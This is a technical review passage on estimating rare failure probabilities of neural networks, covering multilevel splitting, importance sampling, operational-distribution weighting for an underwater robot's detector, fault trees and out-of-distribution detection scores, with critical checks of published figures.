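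If the walks mix the pictures perfectly, each fraction adds 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009 to the relative variance. Eight fractions add 0.0072, which gives a standard error of about 8.5%. Plain sampling needs 1/(10⁻⁸ × 0.0072), or about 14 billion calls, for the same precision, more than 170 times as many as splitting. But for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, splitting at these settings takes 40 million calls and plain sampling fewer than 3 million. The two methods need the same number of calls at a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

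### Checks against proof and plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a problem small enough for formal verifiers to solve. A network with six inputs predicts whether two cars will collide, and the benchmark lists 500 properties, 172 of which the network can violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

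The next experiments used ten test images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure, its estimates agreed closely with those from splitting. Plain sampling with 5 billion draws took about 20 minutes per estimate, while splitting took a few minutes. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as the digits and needed longer walks for similar accuracy. For a much larger network, with about two million weights and 100 classes, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate with only 300 images in the population.

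Another experiment tracked a digit classifier while a training method made it resistant to disturbances of up to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The method can also certify that no disturbance up to a given size makes the classifier fail on a particular picture, but it ran out of memory for disturbances of 0.2 and 0.3. Splitting still gave estimates at those sizes, which showed that resistance to disturbances of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

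These estimates went down to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is too small to confirm. In the collision problem, Webb and colleagues compared accuracy only where the probability was above about 3 in 10 million. The close agreement there is good evidence that the method works for moderately rare events, but much weaker evidence that it works for probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ or below.

Splitting can also give wrong estimates at failure rates that are easy to check. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, ran a standard set-up of subset simulation, structural engineers' name for this kind of splitting, on 100 MNIST digits. The estimated average failure probability was 0.96%, compared with 0.40% from a million plain samples per digit. They attribute the overestimate to a badly chosen threshold that counted too many pictures as failures. Their own method replaces the usual score with a measure of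 how close a picture is to known failures, in a representation learned from labelled examples, and its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller. But plain sampling would also have done well, because a 0.4% failure rate is not very rare and their method used over 660,000 calls.

### Putting a confidence level on the answer

An estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁸ is of limited use in a safety argument without an upper bound on the true value. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) obtain such a bound in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. Their method keeps a set of N samples and repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring one with a new sample that scores higher. In the ideal case, each replacement lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by a random amount that averages 1/N, regardless of the network. The user can therefore work out beforehand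 how many replacements to expect before a failure appears.

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰, whose natural logarithm is about −23. With only two samples, a network at that limit reaches a failure after about 46 removals on average. It has about a 1% chance of reaching 64 removals without a failure, so a network that does so passes the test with a 1% risk of error. At about 50 walk steps per replacement, the test takes about 3,200 calls to the network. Plain sampling would need 46 billion tests without a failure to support the same claim.

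The test is crude with so few samples. A network with a true failure probability of 10⁻¹⁴, ten thousand times lower than required, passes only about half the time. More importantly, the 1% holds only if each replacement is independent of the sample it started from, which Tit and colleagues prove only in the limit of infinitely long walks. Fifty steps may not be enough, and there is no way to tell from the certificate.

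In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues prove a different bound, which holds even if the user stops the run early. With confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability. At 95% confidence, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore means the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. The bound limits overestimates, but it sets no upper limit on the true failure probability, so it doesn't protect against the underestimates that worry safety engineers.

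*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) shows that better walks can improve accuracy. It steers each step with the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. On a simple test problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹², this gave clearly smaller errors than the code of Webb and colleagues for the same number of calls. At 10⁻⁶, the advantage disappeared once both methods had enough calls.

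### Aiming at the most probable failures

Importance sampling can avoid the walks if the testers know which failing inputs to sample around. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) compute these points for ReLU networks whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Gaussian density falls with distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so the most probable failing input is the one nearest the mean. An optimisation program can find it exactly, using one on-or-off variable for each ReLU.

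The program then draws a flat boundary through that point, sets aside everything beyond it, and searches the rest for the next most probable failing input. It repeats this until the rest contains no failing inputs. The testers then draw samples in equal shares from bell curves centred on all the points found, and reweight the results.

In the earlier example of a system that fails above 4 or below −3, the search finds −3 first, then 4, then nothing more. With half of 10,000 draws centred on each point, the standard error is about 3% of the true probability, compared with 27% for ordinary sampling. If the search missed −3 and all the draws were centred on 4, the estimate would again be far too low, so Bai and colleagues make their search exhaustive. They prove that, as failures become rarer, the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy does not grow exponentially with the failure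 threshold.

The number of points can be large even for a small network. In a test on telescope data, using a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the search found 217 of them around a single data point. Sampling then worked well, giving narrow confidence intervals from 50,000 draws. But the search can finish only by showing that no other failing input exists, which is as hard as formal verification, so it can't be used on most image networks.

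Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, instead find a target with an adversarial attack, a program that looks for a small change to the input that fools the network. Attacks are fast but are not guaranteed to find the nearest failure or every separate group of failures. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on the attack working well and cannot handle inputs as large as the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

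### Failures that the walk never reaches

Splitting needs no list of targets, but it too can miss a region. It finds failures by following rising scores, so it works best when scores increase gradually towards them. For example, a network might have two unsafe regions. One has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and scores increase gradually towards it. The other has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but the pictures all around it score as very safe, so a walk of small steps cannot reach it.

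An initial population of 10,000 pictures has a 1% chance of including one from the second region. In the other 99% of runs, the method climbs the slope and reports about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low. The remaining 1% of runs typically start with one failure in 10,000 pictures and report about 10⁻⁴. The average over infinitely many runs is correct, but a user who makes ten runs will probably get ten similar answers, all far too low. Webb and colleagues report small error bars across repeated runs, but these can't rule out a missed region. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* describes sampling methods' tendency to underestimate rare events as well known. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects to approximate robustness estimates in general because they may overlook failing inputs.

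### Whose noise?

Even a perfect estimate holds only for the noise the testers assumed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They trained a program to find a noise distribution that causes many errors while changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The results below are for two CIFAR-10 networks and count only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise.

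| Noise, all within the same limit | ResNet18 still correct | ResNet50 still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Learned to cause errors | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| Deliberate attack on each picture | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For ResNet18, the failure probability rises from 2.8% to 23.7% when learned noise replaces uniform noise. ResNet18 is safer than ResNet50 under uniform noise but less safe under learned noise. Part of ResNet50's lead under learned noise comes from the search itself. When the program used ResNet18 to analyse the pictures, it found noise that lowered ResNet50's score to 80.1%, which was still higher than ResNet18's. The first search had therefore not found the worst distribution, so the learned figures are cautious estimates but not guaranteed lower limits.

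The last row shows why these methods are unsuitable when an attacker chooses the disturbance. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* cites a result that the disturbance an attacker needs to cause an error is smaller than the random noise needed by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that factor is about 55.

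A tiny failure probability around one picture is also weak evidence of how often the classifier will fail in use. ResNet18 misclassifies 12.3% of the test pictures even without noise, which is far more than a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ around the pictures it gets right would add. To estimate the failure probability of the whole system, engineers have to average the local estimates over the operational distribution, as Dong and colleagues did for their underwater robot. The least robust pictures dominate this average, so plain sampling is often enough to measure it. The rare-event methods matter most once those common failures are gone, or when a system processes thousands of frames of the same scene.

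Real pictures also vary in ways that independent pixel noise does not reproduce. A bumpy road tilts and blurs the whole image, and fog lowers the contrast across it. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers in its survey of these methods. Twelve assume small random changes to the input values, two consider changes such as rotation and shifting, and one alters characters in the text given to an image generator. The two on rotation and shifting attach confidence bounds to plain sampling, so their methods are simple and sound but need very large samples for rare failures.

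Splitting could in principle handle realistic variation. Tit and colleagues' 2021 method runs on a list of Gaussian random numbers, which a formula turns into pixel noise. An image-generating network could replace the formula and turn the same kind of list into fog, glare or a new camera angle. The walk would then move through the generator's inputs, and the result would be a failure probability for generated images. To apply that probability to a real camera, engineers would still need evidence that the generator produces fog and glare about as often as they appear in the camera's images.

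## An underwater robot's object detector: weighting each region by how often it occurs

Offshore wind farms and oil rigs have underwater pipes and cables that need regular inspection. Dong and colleagues simulated a small robot for this job. Its camera feeds a neural network that must recognise six objects: the cage where the robot docks, a pipe, a floating ball, an oil barrel and two kinds of gas container.

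Multilevel splitting can estimate how often random noise makes such a network fail on one picture, but the robot processes thousands of different pictures, some kinds far more often than others. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate a failure rate for each of many small regions of the input space and average the rates, giving more weight to common regions. Zhao and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, introduced the method a year earlier on an easy-to-follow example with only two inputs.

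### The method on a two-dimensional example

The example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company. Each input is a point in the unit square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. Entrants train a network on labelled points drawn from a distribution unknown to them. They must then give an upper bound on the probability that the network misclassifies the next point.

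Each cell must be too small to contain two data points of different classes. The closest two such points are 0.004013 apart, measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so cells with sides of 0.004 are small enough, and 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them fill the square.

**Estimate how probable each cell is.** Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. For n points X₁ to Xₙ in d dimensions, the estimated density is

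$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^{d}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where K is the bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A cell's probability is the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. Zhao and colleagues set h to 0.2, the value that best predicted points left out of the fit. That is fifty cells wide, so the estimate captures only broad differences in density. Some of each curve also spills over the edge of the square. If the points were spread evenly, about 29% of the probability would be lost in this way, so the weights need rescaling, a step that the published formulas omit.

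**The program measures the failure rate in each cell.** It draws random points from the cell and counts how often the network's answer differs from the cell's ground truth. The ground truth is the class of the data points in the cell or, if the cell is empty, the network's own most frequent answer there. If the cell contains data points of both classes, which can happen once new data arrive, the program sets the failure rate to 1.

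**Add up the results.** Write λᵢ for the failure rate in cell i and Opᵢ for the cell's probability. If all the estimates are independent, the overall failure probability λ has the mean and variance

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_i E[\lambda_i]\,E[Op_i]$$

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_i \left( E[\lambda_i]^2\, V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\, V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\, V[Op_i] \right)$$

and the 97.5% upper confidence bound is the mean plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to two artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

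| Data set | Cells | Test error | Average cell failure rate, unweighted | Weighted estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the estimate by about two thirds because the network fails mostly near the border between the classes, where the data points are also densest.

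The column headed "variance" in the published table must contain standard deviations. The table lists 0.000004 for this example, and the printed upper bound of 0.004899 equals 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004. If 0.000004 were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the upper bound 0.0088.

### Why the bound is lower than the test error

The method assumes that the data points come from the operational distribution. If they do, the test error estimates the same failure probability, yet is 3.7 times the supposed upper bound. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 1,000 test points, for example, a failure probability of 0.0049 would produce about 5 errors, and the probability of 18 or more would be below one in 100,000. The test error also exceeds the bound for the other two data sets.

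The rule for empty cells would produce low failure rates even for a bad network, though Zhao and colleagues interpret the low rates as a sign that the network is robust. If the network gets every point in an empty cell wrong, its answers are unanimous, so the program takes the wrong answer as the ground truth and measures a failure rate of zero. If the network gets 90% of the points wrong, the measured rate is 10%. With two classes, the measured rate in an empty cell can never exceed one half.

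Errors of this kind are common near the border between classes. If the network's dividing line runs slightly to the left of the true one, the network mislabels everything in the strip between them. If that strip is ten cells wide, the network is wrong throughout nearly all of the strip's cells, but the method records almost no failures there. A labelled test point in the strip would correct the estimate only for its own cell, which on average has 1/62,500 of the total weight.

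The rule can also record failures that don't exist. A perfect network whose dividing line runs straight across the square gives both answers in each of the 250 cells that the line crosses. The program counts the smaller side of each of these cells as wrong, which is a quarter of the cell on average. This gives an unweighted failure rate of 250 × 0.25/62,500 = 0.001, a third of the rate in the Siemens example. Halving the width of the cells would halve the failure rate. So in empty cells, the method mostly measures the length of the network's dividing line.

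The bound is also too close to the estimate. The formula treats the errors in neighbouring cells as independent, so they largely cancel out, but the errors are correlated because a bell curve fifty cells wide shifts the density of many neighbours together. This matters less than the labels, since even a standard deviation fifty times larger would raise the bound only to about 0.0053.

Both papers acknowledge that the majority vote is a strong assumption. It requires the network to do better than random guessing in every cell, and Dong and colleagues concede that this fails if the network performs very badly in some regions. They suggest finding those regions by some new method or paying people to label more inputs. A safety assessment most needs to find these regions, so human labels seem necessary, at least for a random sample of the empty cells.

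### Compressing the pictures

The robot's 256-by-256-pixel colour pictures have far too many inputs for a grid of cells or for density estimation to work. In the standard theory for smooth densities, halving the typical error of a kernel estimate takes about 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 64 times in 8 dimensions and about 1,000 times in 16. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the factor is more than 10¹¹⁸.

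Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the density of pictures compressed by a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the picture from the list. The space of these lists is called the latent space.

1. Compress every picture, to 8 numbers for MNIST digits and the robot's pictures or 16 for CIFAR-10 photographs.
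2. Fit a kernel density to the compressed pictures.
3. Draw k pictures at random and rebuild each one from its compressed form. The region around it consists of all pictures that differ from it by at most a fixed amount at every pixel.
4. Estimate the failure rate λᵢ in each region by multilevel splitting.
5. Average the rates, using the density at each compressed picture as its weight wᵢ:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

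Compression makes the density easier to estimate but, as Zhao and colleagues note, doesn't reduce the number of regions in pixel space, so the method has to sample them. The rebuilt pictures are also blurrier than the originals. Dong and colleagues say the blur mainly affects the background and preserves the essential features of the objects, but the smoothed pictures may be easier for a network to handle than real ones.

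The weighting in step 5 causes a more serious problem. If the pictures are a representative sample of operation, a random draw already contains more of the common kinds, so weighting by density counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90% of pictures are of a common kind on which the network fails 1% of the time, and 10% are of a rare kind on which it fails 20% of the time. The true failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9%. If the density is nine times higher for the common kind, the formula gives the two kinds total weights in the ratio 81 to 1 and an estimate of 1.2%. For representative data, the unweighted average would be correct. Zhao and colleagues mention that average only as an over-simplified version of their method.

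### Results for digits and photographs

Dong and colleagues tested two networks on each image collection, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack program alters the training pictures to make the network more resistant to small changes.

| Network | Test error | Estimated failure probability, 2022 | Estimate by the 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
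| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% | 3.65% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% | – |

For MNIST with ordinary training, the 2022 estimate is 50 times lower than the test error and 77 times lower than the 2021 estimate for a network with the same training and test errors. The 2021 version divided the latent space into cells and assessed the 170,000 most probable ones, so it counted the density only once. The 2022 version's double weighting could explain much of the difference, because it favours the most typical digits, which are usually the easiest to classify.

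Including training pictures probably lowers the estimates too. The 2022 calculation for MNIST used 70,000 regions, the size of the whole collection, including the 60,000 training digits. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 16.28% of the test pictures but only 0.13% of its training pictures. If the CIFAR-10 sample included both sets, that would explain how the network's estimated failure rate with noise could be lower than its test error without noise.

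The other CIFAR-10 network's 31.5% failure probability comes mostly from the noise the method adds. The regions allow each colour value to change by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 steps out of 255. Around one example photograph, the network with ordinary training failed on 42% of such disturbances, while the adversarially trained network had an estimated failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻²². With a less noisy camera, the network with ordinary training would have a much lower failure probability.

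### From the detector to a collision

For the underwater robot, the weighted and unweighted estimates of failure probability were similar because the estimated density was fairly flat. Adversarial training lowered both estimates but made the detector less accurate on ordinary pictures. Average precision, scored from 0 to 1, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On test pictures, its mean over the six objects fell from 0.917 to 0.854, and the score for the docking cage fell from 0.911 to 0.715. An overall failure probability can therefore improve while the robot gets worse at recognising the object it must find in order to dock.

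Dong and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision on test pictures from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520. They conclude from their failure estimates that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

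How a misclassification affects safety depends on the rest of the robot. Dong and colleagues first carried out a hazard and operability study, in which specialists go through the connections in a system and ask what would happen if the data were late, wrong or missing. A wrong label passed from the detector to the path planner could lead to erratic steering, an unsafe distance from a pipe or cable, and a collision. The proposed safeguards include acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance when the detector is uncertain.

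They then arranged these events in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause a hazard. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. An OR gate means any one is enough, so their probabilities approximately add if they are small.

Suppose the robot comes too close to a pipe if the thrusters fail, or if the detector misclassifies the pipe and the acoustic guidance also fails. As invented numbers, let the probability per approach be 0.00002 for thruster failure, 0.001 for misclassification and 0.01 for guidance failure. The hazard then has a probability of about 0.00002 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00003 per approach. Engineers can also work backwards from the highest hazard probability they can accept. If that is 0.000025, and they can't improve the thrusters or the guidance, the detector's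 failure probability must be at most 0.0005 per approach.

The cell method gives a failure probability per picture, but the robot takes many pictures during an approach. With 1,000 pictures and a failure probability of 0.0001 per picture, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% if the failures are independent, but only 0.01% if the detector fails on either all of the pictures or none. The fault tree therefore also needs to include how many failures in a row would mislead the path planner.

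The acceptable probability at the top of the tree is also missing. Dong and colleagues propose using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but note that little data on it exists. Their calculation also covers only object classification, and they leave the location, timing and tracking of detections to later work.

### The other assumptions

The majority vote in empty cells is one of seven assumptions that Dong and colleagues list. The other six are as follows.

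1. **Inputs with different labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.** *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest distance between differently labelled training pictures as 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Half of this distance is the largest radius at which regions around pictures of different classes can't overlap. In SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the measurement worked only after the researchers removed three of the 73,257 pictures, including a duplicate with two different labels. They caution that it describes data sets, not the distributions behind them. More data can only reduce the smallest distance, so Dong and colleagues recommend measuring it again as labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells if it changes much.
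2. **The data follow the operational distribution.** Dong and colleagues accept that this is often false. Their remedy is to fit the density to a separate set of operational data, which needs no labels and can come from earlier products, simulations or experts' adjustments. They also suggest updating the density while the system is in use and watching for sudden changes. A new type of robot has no records of its own to start from.
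3. **Every input in a small enough cell has the same label.** Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately altered MNIST digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, the radius that Dong and colleagues used. People then gave a different label to 21% of the digits altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand. The assumption is therefore false as stated, but random noise is very unlikely to turn a 3 into a 5, so the effect on the estimated failure rate should be small.
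4. **Inputs are evenly distributed within a cell.** Dong and colleagues argue that inputs this similar differ only by noise. They acknowledge that natural changes, such as lighting, may follow another distribution, and that a safety argument would have to justify the choice.
5. **The estimates for different cells are independent.** They call this hard to justify but common in models of this type, and expect Bayesian methods to remove the need for it.
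6. **For images, the choice of regions is the only important source of statistical error.** They defend this for cases where the other estimates are reliable and the sample is much smaller than the collection it comes from. The MNIST calculation doesn't meet the second condition if, as it seems, it drew 70,000 regions from 70,000 pictures.

Ordinary testing needs only independent, correctly labelled inputs from the operational distribution, although Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning matches the rigour of theirs with weaker assumptions. For the MNIST network, an error rate of 2.35% on 10,000 such inputs would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. The cell method is worth its extra assumptions when labels are scarce or when the operational distribution changes, because engineers can keep the cells' failure rates and replace only the weights.

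### When the operational distribution changes

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how far a change in the operational distribution can weaken a test result. They considered a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers simulate several classes of emergency, and the system passes every test.

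Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i, qᵢ the unknown failure probability in that class and pᵢ the share of future emergencies that belong to it. At a confidence of 1 − α, a clean run of tests implies approximately that

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The overall failure probability is the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ. To make it as large as the tests allow, put all the failures in the class that has the most operational use per test. This gives the upper bound

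$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \times \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If each class appears in the tests in the same proportion as in operation, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the bound at 95% confidence is the usual 3/N.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, split among five classes as 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. If the classes occur in the same proportions in operation, the bound is about 0.001. If the third class makes up 10.2% of operation instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.102/6 × 3.0 = 0.051, 51 times higher. An exact calculation gives 0.040, so the formula is somewhat pessimistic.

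The remedy is to test rare classes more often than their expected share requires. With 300 extra tests in the third class, a shift of ten percentage points towards any one class multiplies the bound by at most 2.3, and with 300 extra tests in every class, the same shift doesn't raise the bound.

To use this approach with the robot's six objects as the classes, its engineers would need the pictures within each class to stay the same and the detector to pass every test. The detector makes far too many mistakes for that. The approach also doesn't work with thousands of cells that are mostly empty, because the network might fail every time in a cell without tests, so that cell's whole probability has to count towards the bound. The majority vote avoids this worst-case assumption only by relying on the network's own answers.

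### Broader regions and uncertain weights

Later work mostly replaces tiny cells with broad categories that people can name and test. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each combination of conditions. Its demonstration simulates 5,000 operating cycles of a system such as a pedestrian detector, with or without rain, in high or low wind, by day or night. There are only eight combinations, so each gets plenty of data, but the average for a combination can hide a small group of inputs on which the system always fails. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also uses a few measured conditions instead of pixels, and fits kernel functions to them to describe where a system should operate.

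*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same weighting to language models, with types of task, such as programming in Python, in place of cells. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes before seeing the data. The paper uses a range of priors and reports the resulting range of answers.

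The weights can matter as much as the test results. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an example from that work in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 83.8%. If only 20% resemble the first, it is 62.3%. The 80% and 20% shares are invented, and the shares in the original work were also only illustrative, because nobody had measured how people's questions divide between the two types.

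Where a log of past use exists, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats the weights themselves as uncertain. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each category's share. If mₖ of M logged inputs belong to category k, the range is

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \;\le\; p_k \;\le\; \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where s sets the degree of caution. With s = 2 and a log of 100 inputs, a category that never appeared could still make up as much as 2% of use. A kernel density would give such a category almost no weight if it lay far from all the data.

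A log also has to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if the records only count failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the records conservatively.

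*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) does not assume that successive inputs are independent, an assumption that is also doubtful for the robot's video. It models a system that moves between hidden states, each with its own success rate. On simulated data with strong dependence between successive results, this model's average error was 0.0006, compared with about 0.0075 for two models that do not use the order of the results.

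## Image classifiers shown unfamiliar pictures: uncertainty scores and out-of-distribution detection

The underwater robot's camera will eventually record something missing from the engineers' data, such as a diver or a fishing net. An ordinary classifier gives every picture one of the labels it learned, so it will mislabel any other kind of object. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to catch these pictures. They compute a score from the network's outputs or internal values, or from a separate model of the data, and flag a picture when its score crosses a threshold.

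### What the scores measure

A classifier's last layer produces one raw output per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector uses the highest of these probabilities as its score. A low value means two or more classes have similar logits, so the score measures how far the top logit is above the others. It doesn't depend on how high the logits are overall. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a highest softmax probability of 99.95%, and so do 4, −4 and −5.

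The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −4. The higher energy counts as more suspicious because familiar objects tend to produce at least one large logit, which lowers the energy.

Other scores use the features, the list of numbers e(x) that the network computes just before its last layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, the detector first finds the average features μ of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, relative to the normal spread:

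$$D(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the gap in each direction by the standard deviation there and squares the result, so a gap of three units counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 3 and as 36 where it is 0.5. This formula suits classes whose features form elliptical clouds of similar shape. The nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't require such shapes, is the distance from a picture's features to those of the k-th closest training picture, where the user chooses k.

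Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, can also serve as a score. A generative model, which needs no labels, learns the probability density p(x) of the training pictures. A low density, or likelihood, is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar picture.

### Ambiguous data and missing data

An ensemble can separate two causes of uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and one bit when two classes share it equally. For M networks with predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ and average prediction p̄,

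$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two networks classify a handwritten digit. If both give 50% to a 4 and 50% to a 9, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is ambiguity. The digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, and more training data would not help. If one network is certain of a 4 and the other is certain of a 9, the total is again one bit, but all of it is disagreement. The training data did not settle how to read such digits, and more data might. Statisticians call the ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty. The highest probability in the average prediction is 50% in both cases, so that score does not distinguish them.

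In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues object to using disagreement to detect unfamiliar pictures, because it fades as training data accumulate even though unfamiliar pictures still exist. They trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks with an approximate Bayesian method, which spreads belief over many possible weights. As they added training data, the spread shrank and detection got worse.

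This experiment favours their argument because it trained only a linear last layer on fixed features, and enough data will determine every weight of such a layer. A full network is far more flexible, so any number of training pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks may leave its behaviour on other pictures undetermined. Separately trained networks could therefore still disagree on those other pictures.

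### Confidence with a guarantee

Softmax probabilities are often too high. A network that gives its answers a probability of 99% may be right only 90% of the time. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, replace the probability with a range that has a proven meaning.

1. Divide the scale of highest softmax probabilities, from 0 to 1, into K bins.
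2. Run the network on labelled pictures that it did not train on, and count the correct answers in each bin.
3. For each bin, calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, with a permitted error of δ/K.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled pictures, every interval contains the network's true accuracy in its bin. This holds for any network, no matter how misleading its original probabilities are.

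With ten bins and δ = 0.05, each interval is allowed a 0.005 probability of error, split equally between its two ends. If the top bin contains 1,000 pictures and the network classifies them all correctly, the lower limit is the accuracy a at which 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 would have a probability of 0.0025. Solving a¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0025 gives 99.4%, so the interval runs from 99.4% to 100%. This interval is for accuracy across the whole bin, so the network could still get a rare kind of picture wrong every time.

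The proof requires the labelled pictures and the later ones to come from the same distribution, and Park and colleagues state that it does not cover changes in the inputs. If the system moves to a new site where one in ten of the pictures in the top bin shows an unfamiliar object, the network's accuracy in that bin is at most 90%, but the interval still runs from 99.4% to 100% because the calculation used only the old pictures. Engineers therefore want a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

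### How researchers test detectors

A test usually mixes ordinary pictures with out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures from another collection and compares their scores. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD picture scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation.

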